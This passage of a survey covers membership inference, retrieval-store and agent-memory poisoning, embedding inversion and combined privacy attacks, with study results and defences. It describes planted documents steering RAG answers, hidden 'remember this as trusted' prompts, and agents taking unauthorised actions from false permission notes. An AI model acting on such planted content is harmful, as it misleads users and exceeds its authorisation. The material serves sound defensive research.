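The comparison is more useful for showing the gap between the modes than for ranking the attacks. Chen and colleagues trained only five reference models, far fewer than LiRA normally uses, which probably explains why simpler attacks beat it. Some figures are also inconsistent. The paper gives LiRA's accuracy on CIFAR-10 in audit mode as 56.2% in one place and 59.2% in another, and in one experiment LiRA did better without the true answers than with them.

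Chen and colleagues also gave 10% of the CIFAR-100 training images wrong labels, which raised the confidence attack's accuracy in audit mode from 81.9% to 87.4%. The model has to memorise such images, like the lone examples described earlier. The researchers also measured how well a test serves someone who wants to miss nothing, such as a developer removing unauthorised images. The simple confidence attack was useful for this kind of screening, ruling out 60.7% of the non-members while wrongly ruling out only 0.1% of the members. But it would be poor evidence for an accusation, because at a false-positive rate of 0.1% it identified just 8.7% of the members.

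### Models trained on web text

LiRA takes a lot of compute to run on a language model because every reference model requires another pretraining run. Researchers had therefore mostly tried less compute-intensive attacks on large language models, often with results close to guessing. It was unclear whether the attacks were too weak or the models contained too little evidence of membership.

In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues pretrained more than 4,000 models to test membership inference attacks. The models had 10 million to 1 billion parameters and trained on C4, a public collection of web text. For each training set, the team randomly selected half of a pool of documents, so the documents used in training and those left out differed only by chance. In the main experiment, each model trained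 once on about 20 tokens per parameter, and each attack used 128 reference models.

LiRA did better than guessing at every size, but its AUC never reached 0.7:

| Parameters | AUC |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.592 |
| 85 million | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 0.683 |
| 302 million | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 0.553 |

Attack success does not rise or fall steadily with model size, and Hayes and colleagues can't fully explain the drop at 489 million parameters. More reference models would hardly have helped, since doubling them from 128 to 256 improved the AUC by only 0.2%. When the team kept the amount of training text fixed, larger models were consistently easier to attack.

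Repeating the training data made documents easier to detect. A model with 44 million parameters had an AUC of 0.620 after training once on its whole dataset. Training it twice on half the data, which kept the total amount of training the same, gave an AUC of 0.744. A model with 140 million parameters went from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten. Documents that came late in training were easier to detect than early ones, probably because less training followed to overwrite their effect, and long documents tended to be easier to detect than short ones.

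Of the 1,000 documents that LiRA ranked as most likely to be in the training set of the model with 140 million parameters, 713 were members. That is a strong result when half the pool are members. If only 1% were, the same error rates would make a flag correct about 2.4% of the time.

None of the 713 documents was practical to extract. Even for the easiest one, an attacker who already had the first 50 tokens would need about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of getting the next 50. Success at membership inference didn't correlate with ease of extraction in this test, so counting successful membership guesses is a poor way to estimate how much text will leak.

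These models are small by current standards, so the numbers don't transfer directly to commercial models. But the attack takes more compute as the target gets larger. Running LiRA the same way on a frontier model would mean pretraining a hundred or more models of similar size.

### Fine-tuned, clinical and image models

The original version of a fine-tuned model is often public, so an attacker can compare the two models and needs no reference models of their own. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) describes an attack that does this with one pass of a text through each model. The attack focuses on the tokens that the fine-tuned model predicts incorrectly, because the original model usually also predicts the other tokens correctly, and they therefore provide little evidence of membership. For GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, the attack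 found 66.3% of the members at a false-positive rate of 1%, compared with 17.5% for an earlier attack. If 1% of the candidate texts were members, about 40% of the texts it flagged would be members.

Fine-tuned image classifiers have proved harder to attack. Chen and colleagues' confidence attack was right 82.2% of the time on a CIFAR-100 model trained from scratch, but only 58.2% of the time on one fine-tuned from public weights. They attribute this to the smaller steps of fine-tuning, which leave weaker traces of each record. Text may be easier to attack because a passage gives the attacker hundreds of predictions to compare, whereas an image has one label. The risk also depends on the number of passes over the data and the measures against overfitting, so knowing only that a model was fine-tuned is little help in judging how vulnerable it is.

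Membership is also hard to infer for the pretraining data of image generators. *Black-box Membership Inference Attacks on the Pre-training Data of Image-generation Models* (2026) reports that the usual signals depend on strong memorisation and weaken considerably for pretraining images. The paper proposes changing an image's text prompt and observing how the model then reconstructs the image from noise.

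Hospitals have reason to expect more leakage than Hayes and colleagues found for web text, because their datasets are small. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) points out that models trained on small groups of patients often memorise a lot. Hospital data has been part of this research since *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016). That paper introduced reference models, under the name shadow models, and used them to attack models from commercial machine-learning services. Its datasets included hospital discharge records.

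Clinical data also makes it harder to say what counts as one member. A heart recording consists of many short, very similar windows. *Membership Inference Attacks Expose Participation Privacy in ECG Foundation Encoders* (2026) argues that testing a single window makes little sense, because the private fact is whether the person took part. An attacker with many windows from one patient can combine the evidence from them, so testing single windows may understate the patient's risk.

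According to *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models* (2026), a good average privacy score across patients can hide serious leakage for a few of them. The paper also warns against mistaking a prediction based on common patterns of care for memorisation.

### Different dates, different topics

Many papers reported AUCs around 0.8 on pretrained language models, much better than Hayes and colleagues did. Those researchers couldn't split the training data at random because companies had already trained the models, so they used older texts as members and texts from after the end of training as non-members.

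*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) describes a test set whose members date from before 2017 and whose non-members date from after the start of 2023. Some of the non-members mention events in February 2023, and anyone could separate many of these texts by reading the dates, without access to a model. An attack that succeeds on such texts may have detected that the model assigns lower probability to new names and events, a difference that would exist between new and old texts even if neither were in the training data. Hayes and colleagues cite several studies in which the same kinds of attack barely beat guessing once members and non-members came from the same source.

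The problem can also take less obvious forms. In *G-Drift MIA* (2026), Ranjan, Grover and colleagues test a method that requires access to a model's weights. They change the weights by one small step to make a given answer less likely, measure how the model's internal state shifts, and train a classifier to recognise members from that shift. The members were factual questions and answers used to fine-tune the models. The non-members were questions about later events, or questions paired with plausible but wrong answers.

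Ranjan and colleagues consider the two groups comparable because they share a format and subject. But a model that has already learned that Paris is the capital of France would respond differently to the right answer than to a wrong one even before fine-tuning. The classifier may therefore have learned partly to tell true answers from false ones. Holding back a random half of the correct answers from fine-tuning would remove this difference.

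### Membership tests as evidence

A model's owner can run a membership test before release to find problems. An outsider can run one and accuse the owner of using data without permission. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) treats these as separate settings because the owner may dispute the result in the second. Lawsuits over training data have made such evidence valuable. In *New York Times v. OpenAI* and *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, for example, the plaintiffs allege that developers used their work without permission.

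Zhang and colleagues argue that no membership test on ordinary data can prove that a model trained on a particular text. An accuser has to show that the test result would be very unlikely if the model had *not* trained on the text. To measure that, they would need to train the same model many times without it, but they don't know the rest of the training data or the exact procedure, and couldn't afford the training even if they did.

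Testing the model on other texts known to be absent from the training data doesn't solve the problem, even if those texts are similar. In a simple example from Zhang and colleagues, a model that hasn't trained on a certain article has a loss of either 0 or 1 on it, with equal probability, depending on chance events in training. Its loss on any other unseen article is always 1. An accuser who treats a loss below 0.5 as proof finds no false positives among the other articles and concludes that the test is perfect, even though its false-positive rate for the article in question is 50%.

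Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that attacks also often flag unused records that closely resemble a true member. They imagine an auditor presenting a flagged record to a judge, and the accused company replying that the same test flags similar records it never used. In their view, the attacks can show which group of similar records a model has memorised, but can't reliably show which record in that group was in the training set.

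*Dataset inference* tries to get stronger evidence by testing a whole collection at once, so that weak signals from thousands of passages can add up. As Wu and Cao (2025) describe it in *Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models*, the accuser collects suspect texts and texts that the developer can't have used, calculates several membership scores for each, and trains a classifier to separate the two groups. If the classifier also separates texts left out of its own training, the model apparently treats the groups differently.

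However, any other difference between the groups adds up as well. An author might compare published chapters with unpublished drafts, but published chapters are usually more polished. Zhang and colleagues raise a deeper objection, which is that publication itself changes what other people write. Reviews, quotations and discussions of a published book may be in the training data even if the book isn't, and they make its text more predictable than that of a draft nobody has read.

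Zhang and colleagues do accept tests based on randomness that the data's owner controls. A news publisher could add a random nine-digit number, called a *canary*, to an article before putting it online. Later, the publisher calculates the model's loss on all one billion possible numbers and looks up the rank of the real one. If the model never trained on the article, the real number is no more likely than any other to rank near the top. For a set $\mathcal{X}$ of possible canaries and a rule that accuses the developer if the real one is among the top $k$,

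$$\text{FPR} \le \frac{k}{|\mathcal{X}|}$$

If the publisher accuses the developer only when the number is among the top 1,000, the false-positive rate is at most one in a million. The publisher doesn't need to know anything about the rest of the training data or train any models.

A canary has to be in the article before the developer collects it, so it can't help with work that is already online. Failing to detect the canary also doesn't rule out that the model was trained on the article. The model may not have retained a number that appeared only once, and a developer who has pages rewritten before training may remove the number. Watermarks use the same kind of statistical test, and the owner must also hide them in the data before releasing it.

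An owner who didn't plan ahead can try extraction. The near-complete copies of *Harry Potter* described earlier are much better evidence than any membership score, because a model would almost never produce them by chance. But extraction works only for text the model has memorised well, and Hayes and colleagues couldn't extract any of the 713 documents they had correctly identified.

Better benchmarks address a different part of the criticism. Randomly splitting the data before training, as Hayes and colleagues did in their experiments, gives a fair test of whether an attack works and how often it is wrong on average. It doesn't give the false-positive rate for a particular novel tested against a commercial model whose training data is secret.

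### When membership is itself the secret

Wu and Cao trace membership inference to work by Homer and colleagues on genetic studies in 2008. These studies often published only how common each genetic variant was among participants, which seemed harmless because the figures combined many people. Homer and colleagues showed that someone who had a person's genome could work out whether that person was in the group. Each participant shifts the group's figures towards their own genome. The shift for any one variant is too small to notice, but the evidence adds up over many thousands of variants.

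As with the rare-disease study, the result can reveal a diagnosis. The US National Institutes of Health responded in 2008 by removing such statistics from public access and requiring researchers to apply for them. In 2018 it made most of them public again, with exceptions for studies considered sensitive.

The genetic case meets two conditions that make membership inference harmful. The attacker can get the record without knowing the secret, for example from a DNA sample, and membership then reveals something the record doesn't contain. Many attacks on clinical models don't meet the first condition well, because an attacker who needs a patient's complete medical history to run the test already knows the diagnoses. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025) notes that such an attacker could still learn where the patient received care, but argues that detecting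 membership isn't in itself a privacy risk, especially with de-identified data. The risk would be much greater if the attack worked with only a few facts about the patient. The paper therefore recommends checking what information is enough to reveal membership, and whether it identifies one person.

At the other extreme, anyone can already read a public web page, so learning that a developer trained on it reveals nothing new about the people it mentions, though its owner may want to be paid for its use. Hayes and colleagues' results suggest that membership inference would also be unreliable if the page occurred only once in the training data.

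## Retrieval stores, logs and agent memory

Many deployed language models answer using data they weren't trained on. A hospital's assistant may look up a dosing guideline in a document store, and an agent may use notes saved during last week's session. Attackers can poison this data, leak it or test whether it contains a particular record, as they can with training data. These attacks tend to be easier because the model receives the text itself, whereas training leaves only a faint trace of it in the weights.

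### From document to answer

Before anyone asks a question, the system splits each document into passages. An embedding model converts every passage into a vector, a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. When a question $Q$ arrives, the system converts it too and scores its similarity to each passage $T$:

$$S(Q,T) = \text{sim}\big(f_Q(Q),\ f_T(T)\big)$$

Here $f_Q$ and $f_T$ are the embedding models for questions and passages, often the same model, and sim is usually the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The system gives the language model the question and the $k$ highest-scoring passages, often five. This is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The score doesn't depend on whether a passage is true, who wrote it or who is asking.

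An agent with a memory also writes. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for memory poisoning, describes the cycle with two operations:

$$M_t = U(M_{t-1}, \tau_t), \qquad c_t = \rho(M_{t-1}, x_t)$$

Before session $t$, the system searches the memory $M_{t-1}$ for notes $c_t$ that fit the user's request $x_t$. After the session, it updates the memory from $\tau_t$, the full record of the session. If the agent opened a web page, the record includes the page's text, which can come back as a note in any later session.

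*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four ways agents write notes. An agent may save something because a message tells it to, or because its standing instructions are to keep whatever seems relevant. It may also condense a long conversation to free up space, or turn a completed task into a reusable procedure. Poisoned procedures are especially harmful because the agent carries out their steps.

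### Planted documents

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) presented the first attack in which a few planted texts make a RAG system give a chosen wrong answer to a chosen question. The search must retrieve each text, and the text must then lead the language model to give the wrong answer. In one dataset, texts that matched the question but made no false claim reached the model every time, yet produced the attacker's answer to only 3% of questions. False passages written without regard to the search made up about half of what the model received and succeeded 69% of the time. Texts written to meet both conditions succeeded 97% of the time.

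Zou and colleagues planted five texts for each question. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ToxicRAG*, planted only one, which presented the false answer as a recent correction to what people used to believe. Both teams used 100 questions from each of three public datasets. The table gives Zou and colleagues' results for the language model PaLM 2 and Lu and colleagues' range across four small models.

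| Study | Dataset | Genuine passages in store | Planted per question | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | Natural Questions | 2,681,468 | 5 | 97% |
| Zou and colleagues | HotpotQA | 5,233,329 | 5 | 99% |
| Zou and colleagues | MS-MARCO | 8,841,823 | 5 | 91% |
| Lu and colleagues | Natural Questions | 115–127 | 1 | 86–91% |
| Lu and colleagues | HotpotQA | 200 | 1 | 74–80% |
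| Lu and colleagues | MS-MARCO | 9,139 | 1 | 61–63% |

Five planted texts make up about 0.0002% of the smallest of Zou and colleagues' stores. This share matters little because the search discards nearly all the genuine passages before anything reaches the model. But the system also retrieved exactly five passages per question, and 96% of them were planted, so almost nothing the model received contradicted the false answer.

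Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested attacks on stores that contained more correct passages on the same subject. PoisonedRAG's success rate on Natural Questions fell from 62% to 11%. The team judged answers differently from Zou and colleagues, which may be partly why the rate started at 62% and not 97%. The success rate of a later attack that plants a single text fell from 88% to 50%, and that of an availability attack, which aims to make the system refuse to answer, fell from 85% to 3%. A question that only one document in the store answers, such as one about a hospital's own rule for a rarely used drug, is therefore a much easier target than one that hundreds of documents answer.

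Lu and colleagues' success rates are hard to apply to real stores. Their Natural Questions store held about 120 genuine passages and 100 planted ones, so nearly half of it was poisoned, although only one planted passage was about any given question. They also ran each test once. A second run with nominally the same settings succeeded 71% of the time on Natural Questions, compared with 88% for the same model in the main results. That gap is larger than the attack's lead over any rival attack, which was at most 11 points.

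In a comparison of attacks, PoisonedRAG was limited to one planted text per question. It got that text to the top of the search results for 90% of the Natural Questions items but changed only 30% to 46% of the answers. ToxicRAG reached the top for only 47% of the items but changed 86% to 91% of the answers. Persuading the model seems to have mattered more than ranking first.

Filters that look for suspicious text did almost nothing against most of the attacks Zhang and colleagues tested. One possible explanation, from *RAGSentinel* (2026), is that the attacker controls everything such a filter examines. Defences that combined detection with changes to the prompt or the system worked better, but still only partly.

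### Planted memories

According to Dash and colleagues, some early attacks on agent memory assumed that the attacker could edit it directly. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) describes later attacks that needed only a conversation with the agent or a web page that it would read. Dash and colleagues tried this second kind of attack on two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, and got the attacker's instruction into memory about half the time. The agent that wrote and retrieved notes more readily was easier to poison.

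A saved note does no harm until the agent retrieves it and acts on it. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) measured each step. The attacker controls only a document that a user shares with an assistant, and tries to make the assistant save a false note about the user. The next table covers notes meant to change what an agent does, such as where it sends files.

| Step | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
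|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant saves the false note | 91.5% | 67.0% | 6.5% |
| System retrieves it for a related request | 96% | 95% | 94% |
| Retrieved note changes the agent's behaviour | 79% | 89% | 60% |
| Product of the three rates | 69% | 57% | 4% |

The last row was calculated by multiplication. When the whole sequence was measured for six models, success ranged from 3.0% to 66.0%. For requests unrelated to the note, success was at most 5%, because the system seldom retrieved the note and the agent usually ignored it when it was retrieved.

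Claude Sonnet 4.6 was much less resistant to notes about preferences and beliefs, saving 64.2% of them. GPT-5.5 saved 99.8%, but fewer when the team gave it the memory software and instructions of other assistants, so the rates depend on the whole product, not only the model. When the team tried some attacks on the public websites, ChatGPT and Claude each saved the note in 24 of 25 cases. The team had chosen attacks that had already worked, so these results don't show how often a new attack would succeed.

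Companies have already tried to poison assistants' memory outside the laboratory. Microsoft (2026) reviewed links in email traffic over 60 days and found about 50 distinct prompts, from 31 companies, designed to plant a recommendation in an assistant's memory. Most were behind buttons for summarising a page. Clicking one opened the user's assistant with a pre-filled prompt to summarise the page and remember the company as a trusted source. All the companies were legitimate businesses, and some gave health or financial advice.

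Microsoft counted attempts but didn't measure how many assistants saved the note. It reports that some behaviours could no longer be reproduced in its own assistant, Copilot. Still, the attacker has an advantage here that was absent in the experiments, because the prompt arrives as the user's own message and a defence that distrusts outside documents would probably not apply to it.

### Leaked passages, vectors and logs

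A store can leak data without any attack. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of a junior developer who asks about a project's financial risks and gets text from a restricted file on salaries, because the system never checked the developer's permissions. *SoK: Privacy Risks and Mitigations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2026) notes that staff may also put personal details into a document without knowing that the company will index it.

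Attackers can reconstruct text from its vectors, so storing only the vectors doesn't keep the text private. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (2026) describes a common assumption that a vector keeps the meaning of a passage but not its wording, which a method called vec2text disproved in 2023. Vec2text trains a model to guess the text behind a vector, compare the guess's vector with the real one and correct the guess. This training required about five million pairs of texts and vectors for each embedding model. The method in *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (2025) doesn't need separate training for each embedding model. On emails from Enron, a bankrupt energy company, it recovered sensitive information in more than 80% of cases for every embedding model tested.

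An attacker needs the vectors to do this, and ordinary chatbot users never receive them, so the risk comes from staff, hosting companies and intruders. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that early versions of several vector databases had no login, and concludes that anyone who can read the vectors can in effect read the documents.

Distorting the vectors helps less than one might hope. Adding random noise makes the text harder to recover but also makes the search less accurate. Another proposal multiplies every vector $v$ by a secret number $c$. *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) points out that an attacker can undo this by dividing each vector by its length, since for any positive $c$

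$$\frac{cv}{\lVert cv\rVert} = \frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

Logs often contain the user's question, the retrieved passages and the answer together, so they can expose restricted text to administrators who have no access to the original file. In January 2025, the security company Wiz reported that a database belonging to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, was open to anyone on the internet without a password. It contained more than a million lines of logs, including secret keys and chat histories that could be read without extracting anything from a model. DeepSeek closed the database after Wiz contacted the company.

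### Is a given document in the store?

Membership inference on a retrieval store tests whether the store contains a particular document. This is usually simpler than testing whether a document was in the training data, because the system can often answer a detailed question about the document only if the store contains it.

*Riddle Me This! Stealthy Membership Inference for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Naseh, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that tests whether a document is in a retrieval store by asking 30 ordinary-sounding questions that the document answers. The attack costs less than $0.02 per document. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it found about twice as many of the stored documents as earlier attacks did. Simple detectors flagged the prompts of earlier attacks up to 76 times as often as its own. *Five Queries Are Enough* (2026) describes a later attack that uses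 only five questions.

The questions have to be about facts that only the target document contains. If the store also holds a summary of that document, or the language model learned the facts in training, the system may answer correctly without the document.

As with training data, the attacker must already know a good deal about the record, and learns that this organisation has it. Finding a patient's file in a hospital's store may reveal that the person was treated there, and someone with a leaked compliance memo could confirm which company it came from. Some defences hide the signs that a passage has influenced an answer. According to *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), privacy controls of this kind commonly make the system slower or its answers less useful. Restricting who can retrieve the document also prevents users without access from running the test.

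### Permissions, source labels and memory review

Access control at retrieval limits the search to passages the user may read. The check should run in ordinary software outside the language model, as *Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026) recommends, so that no wording of a question can bypass it.

*Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026) reports a simulation in which a memory search without permission checks returned at least one forbidden note in 82% of 100,000 sets of results. When the search checked permissions before ranking the notes, it returned no forbidden notes in 200,000 sets. This also raised recall, the share of relevant permitted notes that the search finds, by about 30 percentage points, because forbidden notes no longer took up places among the top results.

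Evidence on checking permissions after the search is mixed. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey, cites a study in which checking after the search exposed unauthorised text in 86.1% of queries. In the memory simulation, the same approach kept out every forbidden item. The two results may measure different things, since a search can fetch a forbidden passage that a later check removes before the model receives it. Checking permissions before the search is safer either way, because forbidden text then never enters the intermediate caches and logs.

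The same survey cites a test in which database-level permissions cut leakage between customers from 0.2% to zero over 1,000 queries. It warns, however, that leakage returns when documents are labeled incorrectly or the system has to guess permissions from their text. Access control also does little to prevent poisoning by someone with legitimate write access. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes that a document everyone may read can still contain planted instructions.

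*Source labels* record where each passage or note came from, so the system can give less weight to unreliable sources. In *AuthorityBench* (2026), ranking passages by the authority of their source improved answers more than ranking them by relevance or usefulness. But when an attacker edits Wikipedia or comments on a respected site, the attacker's text gains that site's authority. Microsoft makes the same point about assistants that have learned to trust a whole website.

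A note in an agent's memory can also be wrong even when its source is labelled correctly. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026) tested agents that keep a record of what they have permission to do. Discarding recorded permissions that didn't come from an authorised person removed most of the false ones. The rest cited a real message from an authorised person but misstated what it allowed. Across 30 such cases, agents took the unauthorised action in 58 of 60 trials with the false record and in none of 60 with an accurate one.

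Developers can also tell a model not to save notes solely on the basis of outside documents. Pulipaka and colleagues optimised such an instruction automatically. It cut the rate at which Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, saved false notes about preferences from 95.0% to 6.2%, but an attack adapted to the instruction raised the rate to 64.6%. With the same defence, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro saved no false notes, even under the adapted attack.

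*Memory review* leaves users to decide which memories to keep. Microsoft advises people to look through their assistant's saved memories, delete any they don't recognise and occasionally clear them all. This works well for a short list of plain facts, but less well for a long procedure with one bad step or a false preference that sounds like something the user might have said. Many users also don't know that the list exists.

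### Deletion and retraining

Planting a document in a store can take far less effort than poisoning pretraining data. Graf and colleagues estimate that an outsider would have to try about 190,000 web pages to get 250 comments into a training set, whereas an employee with permission to upload files to a company's store needs only one upload. The document takes effect at once, but only for questions that retrieve it, while a backdoor learned in training responds to its trigger wherever the model is used.

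The operator can delete a poisoned document and its vectors so that later searches don't return it, without the retraining that a poisoned model may need. A hospital can likewise remove a patient's record from a store on request, but text that a model has memorised stays in its weights.

Deletion only works on copies that the operator can find. An agent that read the planted document may have saved a note about it, and the note remains after the document is deleted. Dash and colleagues describe agents that keep revising their own procedures and treat every step that ran without an error as proven, so later versions may depend on a step that the attacker planted. Logs and backups may also hold the text, and if the operator fine-tunes a model on those logs, the document becomes training data, which is harder to remove. To reverse an attack, the operator therefore needs a record of which notes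 came from which documents. Even then, deletion can't undo actions the agent has already taken, such as sending an email.

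## How the threats strengthen one another, and what differential privacy bounds

Attackers can combine the attacks described so far. A few poisoned examples can make another person's record much easier to detect, and data from one privacy attack can improve the next. Differential privacy limits several of these combinations, but its strength depends on its parameters and on what counts as one record.

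### Which privacy attacks imply which

Salem, Cherubin and colleagues (2022), in *SoK: Let the Privacy Games Begin!*, described five privacy attacks as games, like the guessing game for membership inference, and proved which attacks can be turned into which others. They score an attacker by *advantage*, which compares the attacker's success rate $P$ with the success rate $G$ of someone who guesses without the model:

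$$\text{advantage} = \frac{P-G}{1-G}$$

The attacker's advantage is 0 if the model did not help and 1 if the attack is perfect. In membership inference with equal numbers of members and non-members, the advantage equals the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate.

Suppose an attacker's program guesses a patient's diagnosis from the model and the rest of the patient's record. Someone who has the complete record can use the program to test whether the patient was in the training set. They hide the diagnosis, run the program, and answer "member" if the guess is correct. If the program guesses correctly for 70% of patients in the training set and 60% of similar patients outside it, the membership test has an advantage of 0.1. The program's advantage at attribute inference is also 0.1, because only its extra accuracy on training patients counts as leakage. A model that resists membership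 inference therefore resists attribute inference equally well.

The opposite conversion is less efficient. An attacker who knows everything in a record except the diagnosis can guess one at random, fill it in, and run a membership test on the completed record. With $m$ possible diagnoses, the guess is right with probability $1/m$, so the advantage shrinks by a factor of $m$. It halves for a yes-or-no diagnosis and falls to a thousandth for a list of 1,000 diagnosis codes.

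An attacker could even guess the whole record this way, which turns a membership test into a reconstruction attack. Guessing divides the attacker's advantage by the number of possible records, which is ten billion for a ten-digit phone number. In theory, a model that resists reconstruction also resists membership inference, but a factor this large makes that result useless in practice. The web documents that Hayes and colleagues could detect but not extract are consistent with this.

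The most powerful attacker in the scheme chooses all but one record of the training set, names two candidates for the remaining record, and must work out which one the developer used. Salem and colleagues call this *differential privacy distinguishability*. Any limit on this attacker also limits weaker ones.

| If a model resists | Does it also resist | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy distinguishability | Membership and attribute inference | Yes, equally well |
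| Differential privacy distinguishability | Reconstruction | Yes, for attacks that succeed more than half the time on records that differ enough from one another |
| Membership inference | Attribute inference | Yes, equally well |
| Attribute inference | Membership inference | Yes, but $m$ times less well, if the attacker knows the rest of the record |
| Reconstruction | Membership inference | Only in theory |
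| Membership inference | Reconstruction by someone who knows all other records | Not necessarily |
| Any of these attacks | Property inference | Not necessarily |

A model can resist membership inference but not reconstruction, even though anyone who recovers a record also learns that it was in the training set. This is possible because the reconstruction game gives the attacker every other training record, while in the membership game the record is random and the attacker doesn't know the rest of the set. When Salem and colleagues gave the membership attacker the same knowledge, resistance to membership inference did imply resistance to reconstruction. A hospital that gets a good average score in a membership audit has therefore learned little about what an insider with most of the data could do.

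Property inference differs from the other threats because it concerns the whole dataset. An attacker can learn from a model that 60% of the training records came from women, even if the attacker can't tell whether any one woman's record was used.

### Poisoning a model to expose someone else's record

*Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022) was the first paper to show that an attacker can use poisoned data to learn about other people's records. The attacker needs to poison the training set so that the presence of the target record makes the greatest possible difference to the model. Adding copies of the record doesn't work, because the model then learns it whether or not the original was in the training set.

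A nearest-neighbour classifier shows how this can work. It labels an image by a majority vote among the $k$ most similar training images, where $k$ is odd. The attacker adds $k-1$ copies of the target, half with the right label and half with a wrong one, and then a nearly identical image with the same wrong label. If the original is in the training set, it breaks the tie and the classifier gives the right label. Otherwise, the nearly identical image breaks the tie and the classifier gives the wrong label, so the attacker can always tell from the label whether the original was in the training set.

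Neural networks don't have such clean ties, so Tramèr and colleagues made the target image look like an error by adding several copies of it, all with the same wrong label. The correctly labelled original then became an outlier, which strongly affects the model if it is present. In one case, models gave a picture of a ship the right label with at least 99.98% confidence whether or not they had trained on it. With 16 mislabelled copies in the training set, confidence in the right label was between 0.4% and 28.5% if the original was also there, and at most 2.4% if it wasn't. Any confidence above 2.4% therefore showed that the original was in the training set.

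| Attack | Poison | Measure | Without poison | With poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership inference on a chosen CIFAR-10 image | 8 images | Members found at 0.1% false positives | 7% | 59% |
| Extraction of a six-digit number from a language model | 64 sentences | Median number of guesses | 9,018 | 230 |
| Membership inference on everyone else's CIFAR-10 images | Half the training set | Members found at 0.1% false positives | 9% | 16% |

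Eight images were about 0.03% of the training set. The poison had little effect on the images that were already easiest to detect, but a large effect on those that an audit of the clean data would have classed as safe. Among the 5% that LiRA had found hardest to detect, four mislabelled copies raised the share of members found from 0.1%, which is no better than chance, to 43%.

Poisoning can also save the attacker most of the computation. With 16 mislabelled copies of each target, an attack that used no reference models and a single confidence threshold for all images found 43% of members at the same false-positive rate. The saving could matter a good deal for large models, but Tramèr and colleagues didn't test that.

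The attack's conditions are hard to meet. The attacker must know the target, or at least a similar-looking image, before training starts, and must control labels. The poison was also not disguised, so someone comparing images with their labels would have a good chance of noticing it. Model accuracy fell from 92% to 88%, but that attack had 250 targets at once.

The third row of the table could apply to two hospitals that train a model together. Secure multiparty computation, a family of cryptographic protocols, lets them do this without showing each other their records. But the protocols don't check the data each hospital supplies, so a dishonest partner can follow the protocol and still supply data that makes the other hospital's patients easier to detect.

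Other attackers have more control. Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier work in which someone who wrote part of the training code made the model leak training data, and a malicious federated learning server chose a model design that let it reconstruct the data. A company that supplies a pretrained model is in a similar position, because it can alter the weights before a hospital fine-tunes them on patient records.

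### Why combinations work

Duddu, He and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: Colluding Adversaries in Machine Learning Pipelines*, reviewed 28 papers in which poisoning helped a later attack and 12 in which one attack on a finished model helped another. They attribute the effect of poisoning to three changes:

- It lengthens the tail of the data, meaning that there are more rare examples for the model to memorise.
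- It sharpens the difference between the model's behaviour on members and non-members, or between models trained on different datasets.
- It sharpens the difference between the model's behaviour on different groups of people, which helps attribute inference.

One attack on a finished model can help another by giving the attacker records similar to the training data, the make-up of the dataset, or a copy of the model. Duddu and colleagues predict whether two attacks will combine well by checking whether the first produces something the second needs. They then tested five previously untested combinations. The table gives one result for each, which is the best one where they tried several settings of a privacy attack.

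| First attack | Second attack | Measure | Second attack alone | After the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Model extraction | Accuracy of the stolen copy, CIFAR-100 | 56.1% | 34.8% |
| Model extraction | Property inference | Telling a 45% share of one sex from 55%, celebrity photographs | 70.0% | 99.0% |
| Reconstruction | Property inference | Telling a 50% share of one sex from 90%, celebrity photographs | 63.4% | 87.7% |
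| Reconstruction | Attribute inference | AUC, celebrity photographs | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Reconstruction | Membership inference | Members found at 1% false positives, CIFAR images | 1.5% | 3.5% |

Stealing a copy of the model helped property inference most convincingly. The 70.0% baseline varied a lot between runs, but the attack also reached at least 96.5% when the two shares were as close as 47.5% and 52.5%, compared with 55.0% without the copy. Reference models made from the stolen copy evidently resembled the target much more closely than models the attacker had trained independently.

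The gain for membership inference is doubtful. Of the 1,000 members in the test, the attack found 35 instead of 15, and random guessing would have found about 10. On a second dataset, the share of members found rose only from 2.5% to 2.8%. On both datasets, it fell again when the attackers replaced three-quarters of their own data with reconstructed records. Duddu and colleagues suspect that each imperfect reconstruction acts like a slightly mislabelled example, so the errors accumulate.

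The paper predicted that poisoning would make a model harder to steal, because a copy learns rare examples badly. The stolen copy was worse, but so was the original, whose accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 62.2% to 33.7% at the lowest poison rate. The paper gives that rate as 0.05% in one place and 5% in another. Either way, the test mainly shows that a badly damaged model yields a bad copy, and it provides little evidence about poisoning subtle enough to escape notice.

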